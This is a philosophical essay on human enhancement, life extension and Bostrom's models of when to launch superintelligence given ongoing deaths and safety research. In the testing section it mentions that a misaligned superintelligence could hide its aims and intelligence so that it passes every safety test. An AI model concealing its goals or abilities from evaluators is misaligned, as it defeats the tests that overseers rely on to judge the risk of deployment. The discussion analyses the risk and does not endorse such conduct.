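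### Pearce's plan to replace suffering with degrees of bliss

David Pearce, who co-founded the World Transhumanist Association with Bostrom, has a more definite goal. He wants life after the end of suffering to vary only between levels of well-being, which he calls "gradients of bliss". Even the worst hour of an ordinary day would feel good.

One worry is that creatures who always felt wonderful would have no reason to do anything, even eat, look after their children or move away from a fire. Pearce answers that behaviour depends on differences between feelings, not on how good or bad they are overall. In his redesigned world, a burn would feel much less pleasant than what came before, and that drop would make people pull away, as pain does now. Bostrom takes up the same idea and suggests that for suitably built minds, "gradients of pleasure" might play the part that the scale from pain to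 pleasure plays for humans.

The arithmetic supports Pearce's view. Suppose touching a hot stove rates −8 today, lunch rates 3 and seeing a close friend rates 6. If engineers raised everything by 20, the ratings would be 12, 23 and 26, in the same order and with the same gaps. Risky choices would also stay the same. An even chance of the friend or the stove averages −1 today and 19 on the new scale, which is 4 points worse than lunch in both cases. In general, replacing every rating *u* with *au* + *b*, where *a* is positive, does not change the choices of a person who maximises her average rating.

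Choices that involve death are an exception, because being dead still rates 0 while everything else rates higher. Someone whose worst hours rate 12 has more to lose by dying than anyone has today. She would therefore have a stronger reason to be careful with her life, nearly the opposite of the apathy critics expect.

Real nervous systems may not work as the arithmetic suggests. Pain seizes and holds a person's attention, and a drop from great pleasure to moderate pleasure might not get her hand off the stove as fast. The top of the scale may also have too little room. If a scale that now runs from −10 to 10 had to fit into its own top tenth, the 4-point gap between lunch and the gamble would shrink to 0.4, and random changes in mood could swamp it. Bostrom accepts that humans as they are now may be unable to go above some level of well-being without becoming manic, though he thinks that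 minds built differently might. Finding out how much room there is would require measurements of mood, because the logic of the proposal doesn't settle it.

Pearce's answer also deals only with motivation. Under his plan, a widow at her husband's funeral could feel a milder bliss than usual and still do everything a grieving widow does. Many people would feel that something had gone wrong with her. Bostrom's account of emotional capacity includes responding fittingly to events, and the woman in his story can still be upset or angry when there is good reason. He and Pearce may therefore want rather different things when they call for greater well-being. Bostrom's "Letter from Utopia" also warns that all emotions have a function and that "fools will build fools' paradises".

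### Whether the enhanced person would still be the same person

Becoming the composer Joseph Haydn might not be good for Joe Bloggs, an ordinary man Bostrom invents as an example, even if it is better to be Haydn than to be Bloggs. Bloggs would have to replace his memories, aims and personality with Haydn's, and there might be no Bloggs left to enjoy the result. If becoming posthuman is like this, posthuman lives could be splendid without benefiting anyone alive today.

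Living longer raises little doubt by itself about whether you would remain the same person. If a doctor planned to stop your ageing overnight, you might worry that the operation would fail and kill you, but not that you would cease to exist if it succeeded. For deeper changes, Bostrom lists conditions that make survival more likely. The change should add capacities without removing old ones, and it should happen gradually, in steps the person freely chooses. She should still be able to use her old abilities from time to time, and should keep her memories and many of her basic desires and relationships. The change should also make sense as part of her life story.

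Even gradual change may not preserve what matters in survival if the total change is very large. On one influential view, what matters is psychological connection, such as remembering one's past and carrying out earlier intentions, and this connection can fade by degrees. Suppose that a woman keeps three-quarters of her memories, aims and traits through each period of fifty years. She has about 32% of them left after 200 years, and about 0.3% after 1,000 years. By then she has almost nothing in common with her original self, although she never underwent a change that anyone would call death. The philosopher Walter Glannon, whose argument Bostrom reports, concludes on grounds like these that a life of 200 years or more would be undesirable.

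Bostrom replies that people can have projects lasting centuries, and that better memory would stop much of the fading. His best reply compares becoming posthuman to growing up. Adults remember nothing of being one year old, and infants make no plans for middle age. By a strict standard the infant does not survive growing up, but nobody thinks growing up is bad for a child. By a looser standard the infant does survive, and so might a person who became posthuman just as gradually. Either way, the objection seems to prove too much, because it would apply equally to growing up.

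The comparison is powerful but imperfect, because a contented woman of forty has far more to lose than an infant, who has almost no settled plans, loves or convictions. She could also live well as she is, whereas an infant who never developed would have a poor life. And she may have promises to keep. Bostrom agrees that becoming posthuman could be bad for Mr Bloggs if Mrs Bloggs firmly opposes it and his commitment to her matters more to him than anything else, but thinks most commitments would survive the change.

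Bostrom's own conditions meet much of this objection, because someone who satisfied them would lose little. But they also limit how far she can change. If she came to find her marriage, friends and old ambitions trivial, she would hardly have kept her desires and relationships. The gains that most clearly belong to people now alive are therefore the less extreme ones, such as centuries of health, a sharper mind and many more hours as good as the best in human lives today.

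How much this matters depends on whose welfare counts. Bostrom's claim that some posthuman lives would be very good does not require any human to survive the change, since posthumans could be born instead. He adds that preserving identity "is not everything", because people care about things other than themselves and might be content for only part of themselves to carry on. On an impersonal view, a very good life counts the same whoever lives it. But on a person-affecting view, a posthuman who was no longer the same person would be like the thousand islanders who might one day be born, and her happiness would give people alive today no reason to take a risk.

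## The view that much longer or enhanced lives would not be better

A person who kept her health and identity for centuries could still find the extra years not worth having. The English philosopher Bernard Williams argued in *The Makropulos Case* (1973) that this would eventually happen to anyone who lived forever. He took his example from a play by Karel Čapek, in which a court physician tests an elixir of life on his daughter, Elina Makropulos. By Williams's count, she is 342 when the play begins and has been physically 42 for 300 years. She no longer finds joy in anything, and she refuses another dose and dies.

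### Boredom or replacement

Williams explains her condition by distinguishing conditional desires from categorical ones. A conditional desire depends on the assumption that one will still be alive. For example, a man may want painkillers for tomorrow if he is still alive, but hope that he won't be. A categorical desire gives a person a reason to stay alive, as when a mother wants to see her children grow up. On Williams's account, people who have lost all their categorical desires have no reason to go on living, however comfortable they are.

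Williams then poses a dilemma. If Elina keeps roughly the same character, only certain kinds of activity can ever matter to her, and with unlimited time she will exhaust them and become bored. If her character changes enough for new things to keep mattering, the person she becomes may not care at all about the things she wanted a longer life for. Williams thinks an endless life is worth choosing only if the person living it is clearly oneself and the life suits one's present aims, so a change of character like this would fail at least the second condition.

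The philosopher John Martin Fischer replied in *Why Immortality is Not so Bad* (1994) that only some pleasures are self-exhausting. Someone who climbs a mountain to prove that she can may never want to climb it again. But good meals, music, sex and prayer are repeatable if people space them out sensibly, according to a summary of his argument in Against Professional Philosophy (2020). In *Immortality and Boredom* (2014), Fischer and Mitchell-Yellin quote a writer who still loved water after drinking it for 62 years. They add that many desires concern things outside oneself, such as curing diseases or understanding physics, and they doubt that such projects would ever run out. They suggest that Williams's supporters imagine life as a library with a fixed number of books, even though people keep writing new ones.

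The philosopher Shelly Kagan thinks that new books would not prevent boredom. He expects that after a million years of mathematics, a person could meet a problem she had never seen and still feel that she had had enough of the subject. This may well be true of some people, but Williams's argument requires it to be true of everyone, whatever their temperament, and he gave little reason to think it is.

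Fischer concedes that a life consisting only of repeatable pleasures (good meals, pleasant music and sex once a month) would lack much of what people care about. He claims only that someone living it would have a reason to prefer it to death. This answers Williams, but it does not show that the thousandth year of a life would be as good as the fortieth.

Even if a very long life would become boring, that is a better argument for letting people stop extending their lives than for never extending them. Elina lived for three centuries and then declined the elixir, and nobody in the present debate proposes forcing people to keep living. An argument about eternity also has little bearing on a life of 150 years. Fischer and Mitchell-Yellin think even 300 years is too short for a person to run out of interests.

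The other half of the dilemma is harder to dismiss, because it resembles Glannon's worry that people would lose their connection to their distant future selves. A woman of 300 can still want to reach 350 for the sake of aims she formed at 280, so she can always have a reason to go on living. But if connection to one's distant future self matters, later centuries of life should probably count for less when we add up the benefits to people alive now.

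### Kass on the benefits of mortality

Leon Kass, an American physician who later chaired the President's Council on Bioethics, opposes even modest extensions of the lifespan. In *L’Chaim and Its Limits*, published in First Things, he argues that mortality keeps people interested in life, makes them serious, deepens their love of beautiful things, and makes moral greatness possible. He admits that few will agree with him, and that he wishes no more of his loved ones would die.

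On interest, he asks whether professional tennis players would enjoy playing 25% more games, or whether parents whose last child has left for college would want ten more years of raising a family. Perhaps they would not enjoy life 25% more, but a longer life can be better without being better in proportion to its length. Twenty extra years, each half as good as the earlier ones, would still be worth ten of the earlier ones.

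Kass's argument about seriousness is stronger. People who know their time is short have a reason to choose what is worth doing and get on with it, whereas Homer's gods, who live for ever, drift from one passing enthusiasm to another. Kass allows exceptions for the love of learning and the best friendships. People who lived to 150 would still have a deadline, only a later one. At escape velocity they would have no date to plan around, and those inclined to put things off might do so for decades. Even then, death would not be the only deadline, since a father has only one year with his daughter at the age of five, however long he lives.

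Kass also holds that immortals cannot be noble, because nobility requires people to risk or spend their lives for something higher. This argument applies only to beings who cannot die. A rescuer with 500 years ahead of her gives up far more by entering a burning house than one with 40, though she may be less willing to go in. Suppose an outing carries a 1 in 100,000 chance of death. Someone with 40 years left would lose about three and a half hours of expected life by going, and someone with 1,000 years left would lose more than three and a half days. The philosopher Nicholas Agar worries that very long-lived people would give up travel and fast cars for this reason. A reviewer of his book *Truly Human Enhancement* in *Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews* replies that many young people already take dangerous risks, even though they have most of their lives ahead of them.

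### Sandel on gifts and Agar on what people can value

In *The Case Against Perfection*, the Harvard philosopher Michael Sandel (2004) objects to enhancement because it reflects a wish to master everything, which he thinks destroys people's sense that their abilities are partly a gift. He does not claim that enhanced people would be bored or unhappy, and he rejects two more familiar complaints. He argues that enhanced athletes would not make sport unfair in a new way, because some athletes have always had better genes than others. And parents who chose their child's genes would not take away her freedom to choose them, because nobody has that freedom.

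Sandel expects three losses from enhancement. Parents would lose the humility that comes from loving a child they could not choose. Responsibility would grow into a burden, so that a coach who now blames a basketball player for standing in the wrong place might blame him for being too short. Solidarity would also weaken. Sandel argues that the successful owe something to the less fortunate largely because talent is a matter of luck, and that people who had designed their own talents would feel they owed nothing.

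Sandel's argument about solidarity doesn't fit his main example, parents choosing traits for their children. A girl whose parents bought her a talent for mathematics has earned it no more than a girl who inherited one. The argument better fits adults who enhance themselves. Sandel also welcomes medicine, which he says honours nature by letting natural capacities flourish. But decline is natural too, so it's unclear what he should think about slowing ageing.

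Agar accepts moderate enhancement, which improves people to levels within or close to the present human range, but rejects radical enhancement, which goes far beyond it. Philosophical Disquisitions' *Veridical Engagement and Radical Enhancement* (2014) explains his central idea that people value activities they can fairly accurately imagine doing. When Haile Gebrselassie ran the Berlin marathon in 2 hours, 3 minutes and 59 seconds in 2008, ordinary joggers could picture something of what it took. If tiny robots in the blood let people sprint for fifteen minutes without tiring, the race might have to be 262 miles long to be a challenge, and Agar thinks people today would care about it less. Chess is a more convincing example. IBM's computer Deep Blue examined 200 million positions a second when it beat Garry Kasparov in 1997, yet spectators still prefer to watch humans, whose thinking they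 can partly follow.

Agar admits that radically enhanced people might find their new abilities thrilling. But he thinks people should judge the change by what they value now, and by that standard they would be giving up goods they can appreciate for goods they can't. Bostrom, by contrast, gives weight to what people would want if they were fully acquainted with posthuman life.

Philosophical Disquisitions objects that Agar has explained which feats interest people without showing that only those feats are good for them. This seems right, since most people cannot imagine doing original work in quantum physics, yet doing it may still be wonderful. A longer life is also easier to imagine than a mind like Deep Blue, because it contains more of what people already have. Agar's argument is most persuasive against sudden, enormous changes to thought and feeling, and weaker against a series of moderate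 steps, each of which the people taking it could imagine.

### The reversal tests

In *The Reversal Test*, Bostrom and Ord (2006) suspect that much opposition to enhancement is status quo bias, an irrational preference for an option because it keeps things as they are. Their evidence includes a survey that asked Californian electricity customers to choose among six combinations of price and reliability. Of the customers with reliable service, 60.2% preferred what they had and 5.7% preferred the cheaper, less reliable service that another group had. In that group, 58.3% preferred their own service and 5.8% preferred the more reliable one.

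Bostrom and Ord's test for status quo bias works on anything that can go up or down. Suppose a critic thinks it would be bad if people stayed healthy until 100 instead of 80. Bostrom and Ord would ask her whether it would be good if people stayed healthy only until 60. If she says no, she must believe that 80 is a local optimum, a point from which a move in either direction makes things worse. If the best figure were equally likely to lie anywhere between 20 and 200, the chance of it falling within five years of 80 would be 10 in 180, or less than 6%. The critic therefore needs to explain why both changes would be worse, and if she can't, bias is a likely reason for her view.

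Under Kass, the President's Council on Bioethics came close to asking itself the question. In its report *Beyond Therapy*, the council wondered whether lives had already become too long, then said that it would not favour shortening them. It also accepted, according to The New Atlantis, that the moral case for living longer is "very strong", and it approved of two of the three ways of extending life that it considered. It never explained why the present maximum lifespan should be about right.

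Bostrom and Ord consider four reasons a critic might give for keeping a human trait at its present level, using intelligence as their main example. The first is that evolution has already found the best level. This is plausible for the size of the heart relative to the body, but evolution favours reproduction, not happiness, and people no longer live as they did in the Stone Age. The second is that change is disruptive. If everyone became four inches taller, people would have to replace clothes, cars and doorways and would gain little, so the present height may be worth keeping. For intelligence, Bostrom and Ord think the disruption would happen once and the benefits would last. The third reason is risk, though cleverer people might be better at preventing pandemics and other disasters. The fourth is that a big enough change would replace the person it was supposed to benefit, an objection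 they consider weak for small changes.

Because people can argue about those explanations endlessly, Bostrom and Ord devised a second test, the double reversal. In it, a poison enters the water supply and will cause everyone mild brain damage. Nobody can remove it, but doctors have a safe gene therapy that permanently raises intelligence by just enough to cancel the harm. Almost everyone would use it. Years later the poison begins to disappear, and if people do nothing, they will become cleverer than they have ever been. It seems absurd to add more poison to prevent this. Anyone who agrees thinks it is good, all things considered, to end up with enhanced intelligence, and would have the same reason to use the therapy if the water had never been poisoned.

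Neither test works against every critic. Sandel may pass the first one, as Bostrom and Ord acknowledge, because he would like parents to have less control over their children's traits than they have now. Agar's view also largely survives, because the tests are most powerful for small changes, which he accepts. Bostrom and Ord grant that the tests are less conclusive for very large changes. But they challenge people like him to imagine one poisoning after another, each followed by therapy and recovery, until average intelligence is far above today's, and to say at which point people should have kept the brain damage. Agar could reply that every step was good for those who took it, even though people at the start would have found the final result alien.

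Other philosophers think the present can deserve some preference simply because it is what people have. Davies, in *Enhancement and the Conservative Bias*, discusses evaluative conservatism, the position that people should give some extra weight to the values in their existing way of life even when a change promises significant goods. This preference needn't be a bias. A happily married man would not exchange his wife for someone slightly wittier or slightly duller, and nobody would expect him to justify this by showing that her level of wit is ideal. Clarke (2016) likewise argues that critics can meet the burden of proof in a way that Bostrom and Ord overlooked, and that their test applies to fewer cases than they believed. However, people feel this kind of attachment to things they love, not to ailments like arthritis. It gives them a reason to hesitate over changing their characters, but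 hardly any reason to refuse another thirty healthy years.

### The experience machine

If machines could produce any feeling at will, people might have perfectly happy lives in which they achieved nothing. In *Anarchy, State, and Utopia* (1974), the philosopher Robert Nozick imagined a tank in which you float with electrodes attached to your brain. You have whatever experiences you chose beforehand, such as writing a great novel or making a friend, and you believe they are real. Nozick thought most people would refuse to plug in, because they want to do things and not just feel as if they were doing them, to be a certain sort of person, and to have contact with something deeper than a world people have made. If he is right, improving people's experiences is not enough to improve their lives.

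People might instead refuse because they are reluctant to leave the life they have. To test this, Felipe De Brigard reversed the story in *If You Like It, Does It Matter If It's Real?* (2010). He told students to imagine that they were already in a machine and could choose to leave. When he told them only that their real life was unlike the one they knew, 46% chose to stay. When he told them they were really rich artists in Monaco, 50% stayed, and when he told them they were really prisoners in a maximum-security jail, 87% did. If people cared about reality above all else, nearly all of them should have left.

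Dan Weijers tried to remove the status quo from the choice in *Nozick's Experience Machine Is Dead, Long Live the Experience Machine!* (2014). In a version close to Nozick's, 84% of his participants rejected the machine. He then described a stranger who had unknowingly spent half his life in a machine and half in reality, with nearly all his best experiences in the machine. Asked what would be best for the stranger himself, 55% chose the machine and 45% chose reality. The two versions differ in several ways, including whose life is at stake, so the fall from 84% to 45% can't be attributed to status quo bias alone. Still, Nozick's original story clearly exaggerates how much people value reality for its own sake. Some people do value it that way, since close to half of the participants in these studies still chose reality when the machine was the familiar option or when neither option was.

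### Purpose when machines do everything better

People could live in the real world and still have nothing useful to do. Fischer and Mitchell-Yellin relied on the search for cures to keep immortals interested, but that search would no longer need people if AI did it. Bostrom takes up this problem in *Deep Utopia* (2024), which assumes that superintelligence has arrived safely and that people share in its benefits.

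He distinguishes shallow redundancy from deep redundancy. Under shallow redundancy, nobody needs to work for a living, and people fill their time with sport, study, shopping and family life, much as many retired people do. Under deep redundancy, much of that becomes pointless too. Nobody needs to exercise if a pill makes the body as fit, or to study if a device can put the knowledge straight into the brain. An AI that predicts your tastes better than you can would choose better curtains. It might even be better at bringing up your children, except for whatever a child needs specifically from her own parents.

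Bostrom thinks life could still be very good, and he gives five layers of defence. The first is pleasure, which he thinks people are too quick to dismiss as trivial. The second is the texture of experience, since people could spend their days absorbed in beauty or understanding instead of in a drugged stupor. The third is activities that people do for their own sake. The fourth is artificial purposes, which people adopt to have something to strive for. For example, a woman who sets out to win a chess tournament by her own thinking cannot hand the task to a computer, because then she would not have done it. The fifth is social and cultural ties. A machine cannot replace you if your friend wants *you* to sing at her wedding, or if you promised your grandfather that you would tend his grave.

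These purposes seem real enough. People still play chess after nearly thirty years of superior computers. But most chess players have other things in their lives that matter more, and sceptics question whether a life could consist of such purposes alone. The philosopher Bernard Suits raised this worry long before Bostrom, in *The Grasshopper* (1978). He defined playing a game as a voluntary attempt to overcome unnecessary obstacles, and argued that in a utopia without needs, games would be all that was left to do. His hero then foresees that most people could not bear this, because they need to believe that they are useful. In a footnote to *Full speed ahead!*, the mathematician Olle Häggström suspects that most readers will respond to Bostrom's scenarios with something like "yuck".

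How much such a reaction counts depends on what people would give up to avoid the loss. Doctors find deep purpose in treating the sick, but nobody would bring back smallpox to give them more of it. So ending disease can be well worth it even if the loss of useful work is a real harm. That loss is a stronger objection to enhancement, because someone who tripled her intelligence and still found that machines did everything better might reasonably wonder what the extra intelligence was for.

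### Unequal access and entrenched elites

Longer or enhanced lives could also be good for each person who gets one but bad for society. Kass mentions the fear that the world might be divided into mortals and immortals as well as rich and poor. Sandel describes a similar worry that the enhanced and the unenhanced could become separate subspecies, although he thinks this worry avoids the question of whether enhancement is desirable at all. Agar, in *Humanity's End*, warns that radically enhancing only some people could end in tyranny over the rest. He also fears that enhanced people would have a higher moral status than ordinary humans and could then justify sacrificing ordinary humans, much as scientists now sacrifice animals. His reviewer in Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews replies that beings with better moral judgment might treat ordinary humans better than humans treat animals.

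Bostrom and Ord also apply their test to inequality. They ask whether, if it would be bad for the wealthy to become cleverer, it would be good for them to suffer slight brain damage. They also ask whether it would have been better to teach nobody to read when only elites had schooling. These are good replies to anyone who opposes every unequal benefit, but they do less to answer Agar, who fears what a much more powerful group could do to a weaker one. Literate elites never became so superior that others could not catch up.

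Agar also objects to how researchers would test anti-ageing treatments. Healthy, comfortable young people would have little reason to risk their lives in early trials, so he expects researchers to pay the poor and desperate to do it, for the eventual benefit of the rich.

Equal access would not prevent long-lived people from holding on to power. If each of a hundred senior posts falls vacant every 25 years on average, four open up each year. If people hold them for 150 years, only two open up every three years. Longer lives also give fortunes more time to grow. At a real return of 3% a year, an untouched investment becomes about four times as large in 50 years and about 370 times as large in 200. Kass adds that experience makes most people less curious, less ambitious and less indignant at injustice, so societies depend on the young for renewal. Nobody knows how much of this change comes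 from ageing brains, which medicine might restore, and how much comes from experience itself.

In a democracy, term limits and wealth taxes could deal with much of this, if voters adopted them before long-lived people became powerful enough to block them. Dictatorships are a harder case. Francisco Franco ruled Spain until he died in 1975, and Spaniards voted in free elections less than two years later. If he had not aged, they might have waited much longer.

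## The view that superintelligence should come soon because people are dying

About 170,000 people die every day, and nearly all of these deaths are simply losses. In *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, Bostrom argues that they are a reason to build superintelligence fairly soon, even if doing so might kill everyone.

Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, who want a worldwide ban on advanced AI, called their 2025 book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. Bostrom replies that one could equally say everyone dies if nobody builds it. He compares humanity to a patient with severe heart disease who is considering a bypass operation. Without it, she can expect to live for several months, with a slowly rising risk of a fatal attack. The operation might kill her immediately, but if it succeeds she gains many healthy years. She could also wait for a better surgeon, but she might die waiting. Critics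 of AI companies often compare them to people playing Russian roulette, which Bostrom thinks is the wrong comparison because someone who declines to play goes home safely.

The patient stands for the people now alive, because Bostrom adopts a person-affecting view. This choice is surprising, since he argued in "Astronomical Waste" (2003) that on an impersonal view even very long delays could be worthwhile if they made catastrophe less likely. He also leaves out what he calls arcane matters, such as aliens and the moral status of digital minds.

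### Launching now or never

Bostrom first compares launching superintelligence today with never launching it. Without superintelligence, the average person alive has about 40 years left, because world life expectancy is roughly 73 and the median age is a little over 30. He assumes that with it, rejuvenation medicine would keep everyone's risk of death at the level of a healthy 20-year-old in a rich country.

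That risk is between 0.05% and 0.08% a year. If it never changed, the average time until death would be one divided by the risk, just as it takes six rolls of a die on average to get a six. If we take 0.07% as typical, the average is 1 ÷ 0.0007, or about 1,400 years. Half of all people would die within the first 970 years, mostly from accidents and violence, and a few would live for many thousands of years.

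Let *x* be the probability that the launch immediately kills everyone. Launching then gives each person an average of (1 − *x*) × 1,400 years, and never launching gives 40. Launching is better if *x* is below 1 − 40/1,400, which is about 97%.

The same reasoning works for other numbers. Let *m*₀ be the yearly death rate without superintelligence and *m*₁ the rate after a successful launch, so that the average remaining lifespans are 1/*m*₀ and 1/*m*₁. Let *q*₀ and *q*₁ be the quality of life before and after. Launching raises expected QALYs if (1 − *x*)*q*₁/*m*₁ is greater than *q*₀/*m*₀, which means that

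*x* < 1 − (*q*₀*m*₁)/(*q*₁*m*₀).

If life after the launch were twice as good as it is now, the threshold would rise from 97.1% to 98.6%. But if superintelligence cured some diseases without slowing ageing, so that people gained only 20 years, the threshold would fall to 1 − 40/60, or about 33%. Life would then have to be almost seven times as good as it is now to raise the threshold to 90%.

Bostrom said online that he picked the figure of 1,400 somewhat arbitrarily. He only wanted to show that life expectancy can rise even when the risk is high, because he had seen opponents of AI claim the opposite. The simple model also leaves out the patient's option of waiting for a better surgeon.

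### When another year of safety work is worth the deaths

Bostrom next assumes that safety research reduces the risk by a fixed proportion each year. Waiting a year then means that some people die and lose whatever chance they had of a very long life, but it also makes the launch safer and lets people live through another ordinary year.

Suppose the risk is 20% and research cuts it by a tenth each year. The model assumes people have an average of 40 years left to live, so 2.5% of them die each year. Each person who dies during a year's delay loses an 80% chance of 1,400 years, which is a loss of 28 years when averaged over everyone. The year of research lowers the risk by two percentage points, which is also worth 28 years, and the extra year of ordinary life brings the total benefit to 29, so waiting is barely worthwhile. If the risk is 50%, the average loss from deaths is only 17.5 years,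 because those who die lose a 50% chance of the 1,400 years instead of an 80% chance. The benefit of waiting rises to 71 years, so waiting is clearly right.

To find the moment when waiting stops being worthwhile, set the cost equal to the benefits. If *r* is the continuous rate at which research reduces the risk, the best time to launch is when the risk has fallen to

*p*\* = (*m*₀ − *m*₁)/(*m*₀ + *r*).

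If the risk falls by a tenth each year, *r* is 0.105, so *p*\* is 0.0243/0.130, or 18.6%. Reaching *p*\* from a starting risk of *p*₀ takes (1/*r*) × ln(*p*₀/*p*\*) years, which is about 8 months from 20% and 9.4 years from 50%. These results agree with the formula in Bostrom's first appendix and with his table. About a fifth of people now alive would die during the 9.4-year wait, but average remaining life would still rise from 700 years to about 910.

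Best time to wait on this model, by starting risk and by how much research reduces the risk each year:

| Yearly reduction in risk | 5% risk | 20% risk | 50% risk | 80% risk | 95% risk |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | none | none | none | 14.3 years | 31.4 years |
| 10% | none | 8.1 months | 9.4 years | 13.8 years | 15.5 years |
| 50% | 6.8 months | 2.6 years | 3.9 years | 4.6 years | 4.8 years |
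| 90% | 8.2 months | 1.3 years | 1.7 years | 1.9 years | 2.0 years |

One figure here differs from Bostrom's. He printed a wait of 14.3 years for a 95% risk and 1% yearly progress, but a reader who reran the model found that it should be 31.4 years.

An early launch is favoured when safety research progresses either very slowly or very fast. If progress is very slow, most people who are waiting would die before AI became much safer. Very fast progress would make it safer within a year or two, leaving little reason to wait longer. The longest waits are justified when progress is moderate, so that each year of research helps somewhat, and the starting risk is high.

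However, the model overstates the harm of a short wait. It assumes a death rate of 2.5% a year, which would mean about 200 million deaths among 8 billion people, but 170,000 deaths a day is only about 62 million a year, or 0.8%. The average of 40 remaining years is reasonable, but most of the deaths lie decades ahead, when today's young people are old. With the actual death rate in the formula, the best time to launch is when the risk has fallen to about 6%, and the best wait from a 20% risk is about eleven years instead of eight months. This makes the finding that people should usually wait only briefly much less secure, but it doesn't affect the 97% threshold, which depends only on averages over whole lifetimes.

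### Impatience, better lives and diminishing returns

People often care less about benefits far in the future. At a discount rate of 3% a year, a year of life a century from now counts for about 5% of a year today. The 1,400 years are then worth about 33 present years, and the 40 years about 18. In the choice between now and never, the acceptable risk falls from 97% to 44%. If research reduces the risk by a tenth each year, the best wait lengthens from 8 months to 2.6 years for a starting risk of 20%, and from 9.4 to 11.3 years for a starting risk of 50%.

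Better lives after the launch favor launching sooner. If they are twice as good as lives today, still with 3% discounting, it is best to launch at once at a 20% risk and after 6.7 years at a 50% risk. But even if the lives were infinitely good, it would be best to wait about three and a half years at a 50% risk, because people killed by the launch would miss those lives just as people who die before it do. Large gains in quality can also reverse the effect of impatience. An impatient person who expects a modest improvement is reluctant to risk her present life for benefits in distant centuries, but if she expects life to become far better, she wants that to start soon.

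Most people would also refuse a coin toss that either doubled their remaining life or killed them on the spot, which suggests that they value the added years less than the ones they already have. Bostrom takes a typical estimate from health economics, on which the value of a life rises with its length to the power 0.74. Doubling a life then makes it about 1.67 times as valuable, so the toss would be worth taking only if the chance of winning were at least 60%. With this adjustment, the best wait is 1.1 years if the starting risk is 20% and 8.4 years if it is 50%. Bostrom's refinements move the launch date by a few years, but the launch would still have an 18% to 21% chance of killing everyone, which most people would not call safe.

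### Swift to harbor, slow to berth

These calculations all assume that safety research helps equally at every stage. Bostrom thinks it will help most just after developers have a system they could launch, but before they launch it. Researchers can then probe the real system under controlled conditions and use it to speed up their own work, whereas earlier they could study only weaker systems and theories. He expects these gains to shrink as researchers solve the easier problems.

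In one of his scenarios, research reduces the risk at a yearly rate of 70% for the first three and a half months, 25% for the next year, 5% for the five years after that, and 2% from then on. A 50% risk falls to about 35% in the first period and 26% in the second, but only to 20% over the following five years. Roughly the same number of people die in each year of waiting, so it is best to wait about 1.3 years, while the risk is falling quickly, and then launch.

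If each year of work before the system is finished cuts the risk by only 5%, it also makes sense to finish it sooner. Five years of preliminary research would lower a 50% risk to 39%. Skipping those years and pausing for 1.3 years once the system is finished would lower it to 26%, and the launch would come 3.7 years earlier. Bostrom's motto for this approach is "swift to harbor, slow to berth", meaning that developers should build the system quickly and then be careful about deploying it.

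The motto depends on being able to stop in the harbor. If a rival is close behind and a developer has to deploy the system on arrival, hurrying has raised the risk from 39% to 50%. The motto also depends on those rates of progress, which Bostrom assumes rather than measures, and on researchers progressing just as rapidly if they skipped the preliminary work. People who have spent five years learning how to probe weaker systems might well make more progress in those first months.

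Testing lets developers choose when to launch based on what they find, instead of fixing a date in advance. In Bostrom's model, the initial risk is equally likely to be any of seven values from 1% to 99%, averaging 50%, and a system fails each test with a probability equal to its risk. If developers tested immediately, one pass would lower their estimate of the risk to about 20%, and one failure would raise it to about 80%. They should launch sooner after repeated passes and later after repeated failures. In one scenario testing shortens the average wait from 6.3 to 4.2 years, and in another it lengthens it from 1.3 to 3.2 years. But the model assumes that a dangerous system is more likely to fail, and one that could hide its aims and its intelligence would pass every time. Häggström, criticising Amodei, warns that a misaligned superintelligence might do this.

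The danger of waiting may change. AI that falls just short of superintelligence might spread the ability to make biological weapons or provoke a major war, which would be a reason to keep the pause short. A treatment for ageing would be a reason to allow a longer pause. Bostrom calculates that if people became confident that age-related decline would drop by 90% within five years, they could wait 50 years for safer AI with fewer deaths than now occur in ten years.

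That possibility matters for Amodei's forecasts, because he expects powerful AI to slow ageing without being beyond human comprehension. If he is right, the person-affecting case for hurrying to superintelligence becomes much weaker. Bostrom thinks a rapid fall in death rates before superintelligence is unlikely, because new treatments must go through trials and then reach billions of people. Readers complained that he never estimated the probability of such a breakthrough. Bostrom replied, without giving a number, that progress in longevity medicine or in cryonics (freezing the dead in the hope of reviving them later) would be a good reason to take longer over AI. He added that he would favour a much slower pace if people could somehow become safe both individually and collectively.

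### The old, the young and the "full cup"

An average of 40 remaining years hides a conflict of interest between people with different life expectancies. Suppose a man has 8 years left, a woman has 60, and research reduces the risk by a tenth each year. On Bostrom's formula, the man should accept a launch once the risk is below 54%, and the woman should wait until it falls to 13%. If the risk is now 50%, he would launch today, but she would wait almost 13 years, by which time he would probably be dead.

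People who are sick, poor or miserable also have less to lose and more to gain from superintelligence. Some ethicists, called prioritarians, think a benefit matters more if it goes to someone worse off. Bostrom argues that on this view superintelligence should come even sooner than the averages suggest. Poor countries have younger populations, but this does not reverse the conclusion, because people there still have fewer years left on average than people in rich countries. He also thinks the effects of affection between generations roughly cancel out, since a grandmother may want a later launch for her grandchildren's sake and they may want an earlier one for hers.

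The old have fewer years left, but it is less obvious that they are worse off, because they have already lived longer. Bostrom rejects the idea that past years weaken a person's claim. He imagines a ten-year-old and a twenty-year-old who will both die at thirty unless they receive a drug that would let them live to fifty, and there is only one dose. He finds it implausible that the ten-year-old has the better claim just because he has lived for less time.

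What Bostrom calls the "full cup" view is a more serious challenge. It holds that dying before about seventy is bad, but that living much longer adds little because a life of that length is already full. This differs from the familiar idea that everyone deserves a fair share of years. If people normally lived to 500, a fair share would rise accordingly, but a full cup would still be about seventy years.

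The view would overturn the conclusion about risk. Say a woman of twenty can expect to live 46 of the 50 years before her seventieth birthday, and superintelligence would raise this to 49. If later years count for nothing, she should accept a risk of at most 1 − 46/49, or about 6%. A man of 75 could neither gain nor lose any years that count. Almost all the danger of an early launch would therefore fall on the young, whose interests would also weigh more because they have not yet had their full share of life. The prospect of better lives would still favour launching, but the deaths of the old would hardly count.

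Bostrom answers that people confuse a person's age with what usually comes with it. At eighty many people are ill, lonely and in pain, and have little to look forward to, so they understandably see limited appeal in more of the same. That doesn't show that a healthy eighty-year-old, with friends who can also expect to live for centuries, would gain nothing from another decade. The very old patients who would not trade away their remaining time, even for excellent health, also count against the claim that life stops being valuable at seventy. This answer seems good, but the value of extra years could still decline quite steeply, and we can't check how people would value them after two centuries of good health.

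### How a pause could backfire

No single person can set the date for superintelligence, and attempts to delay it would have other effects. Bostrom lists more than a dozen ways a pause, or a campaign for one, could go wrong.

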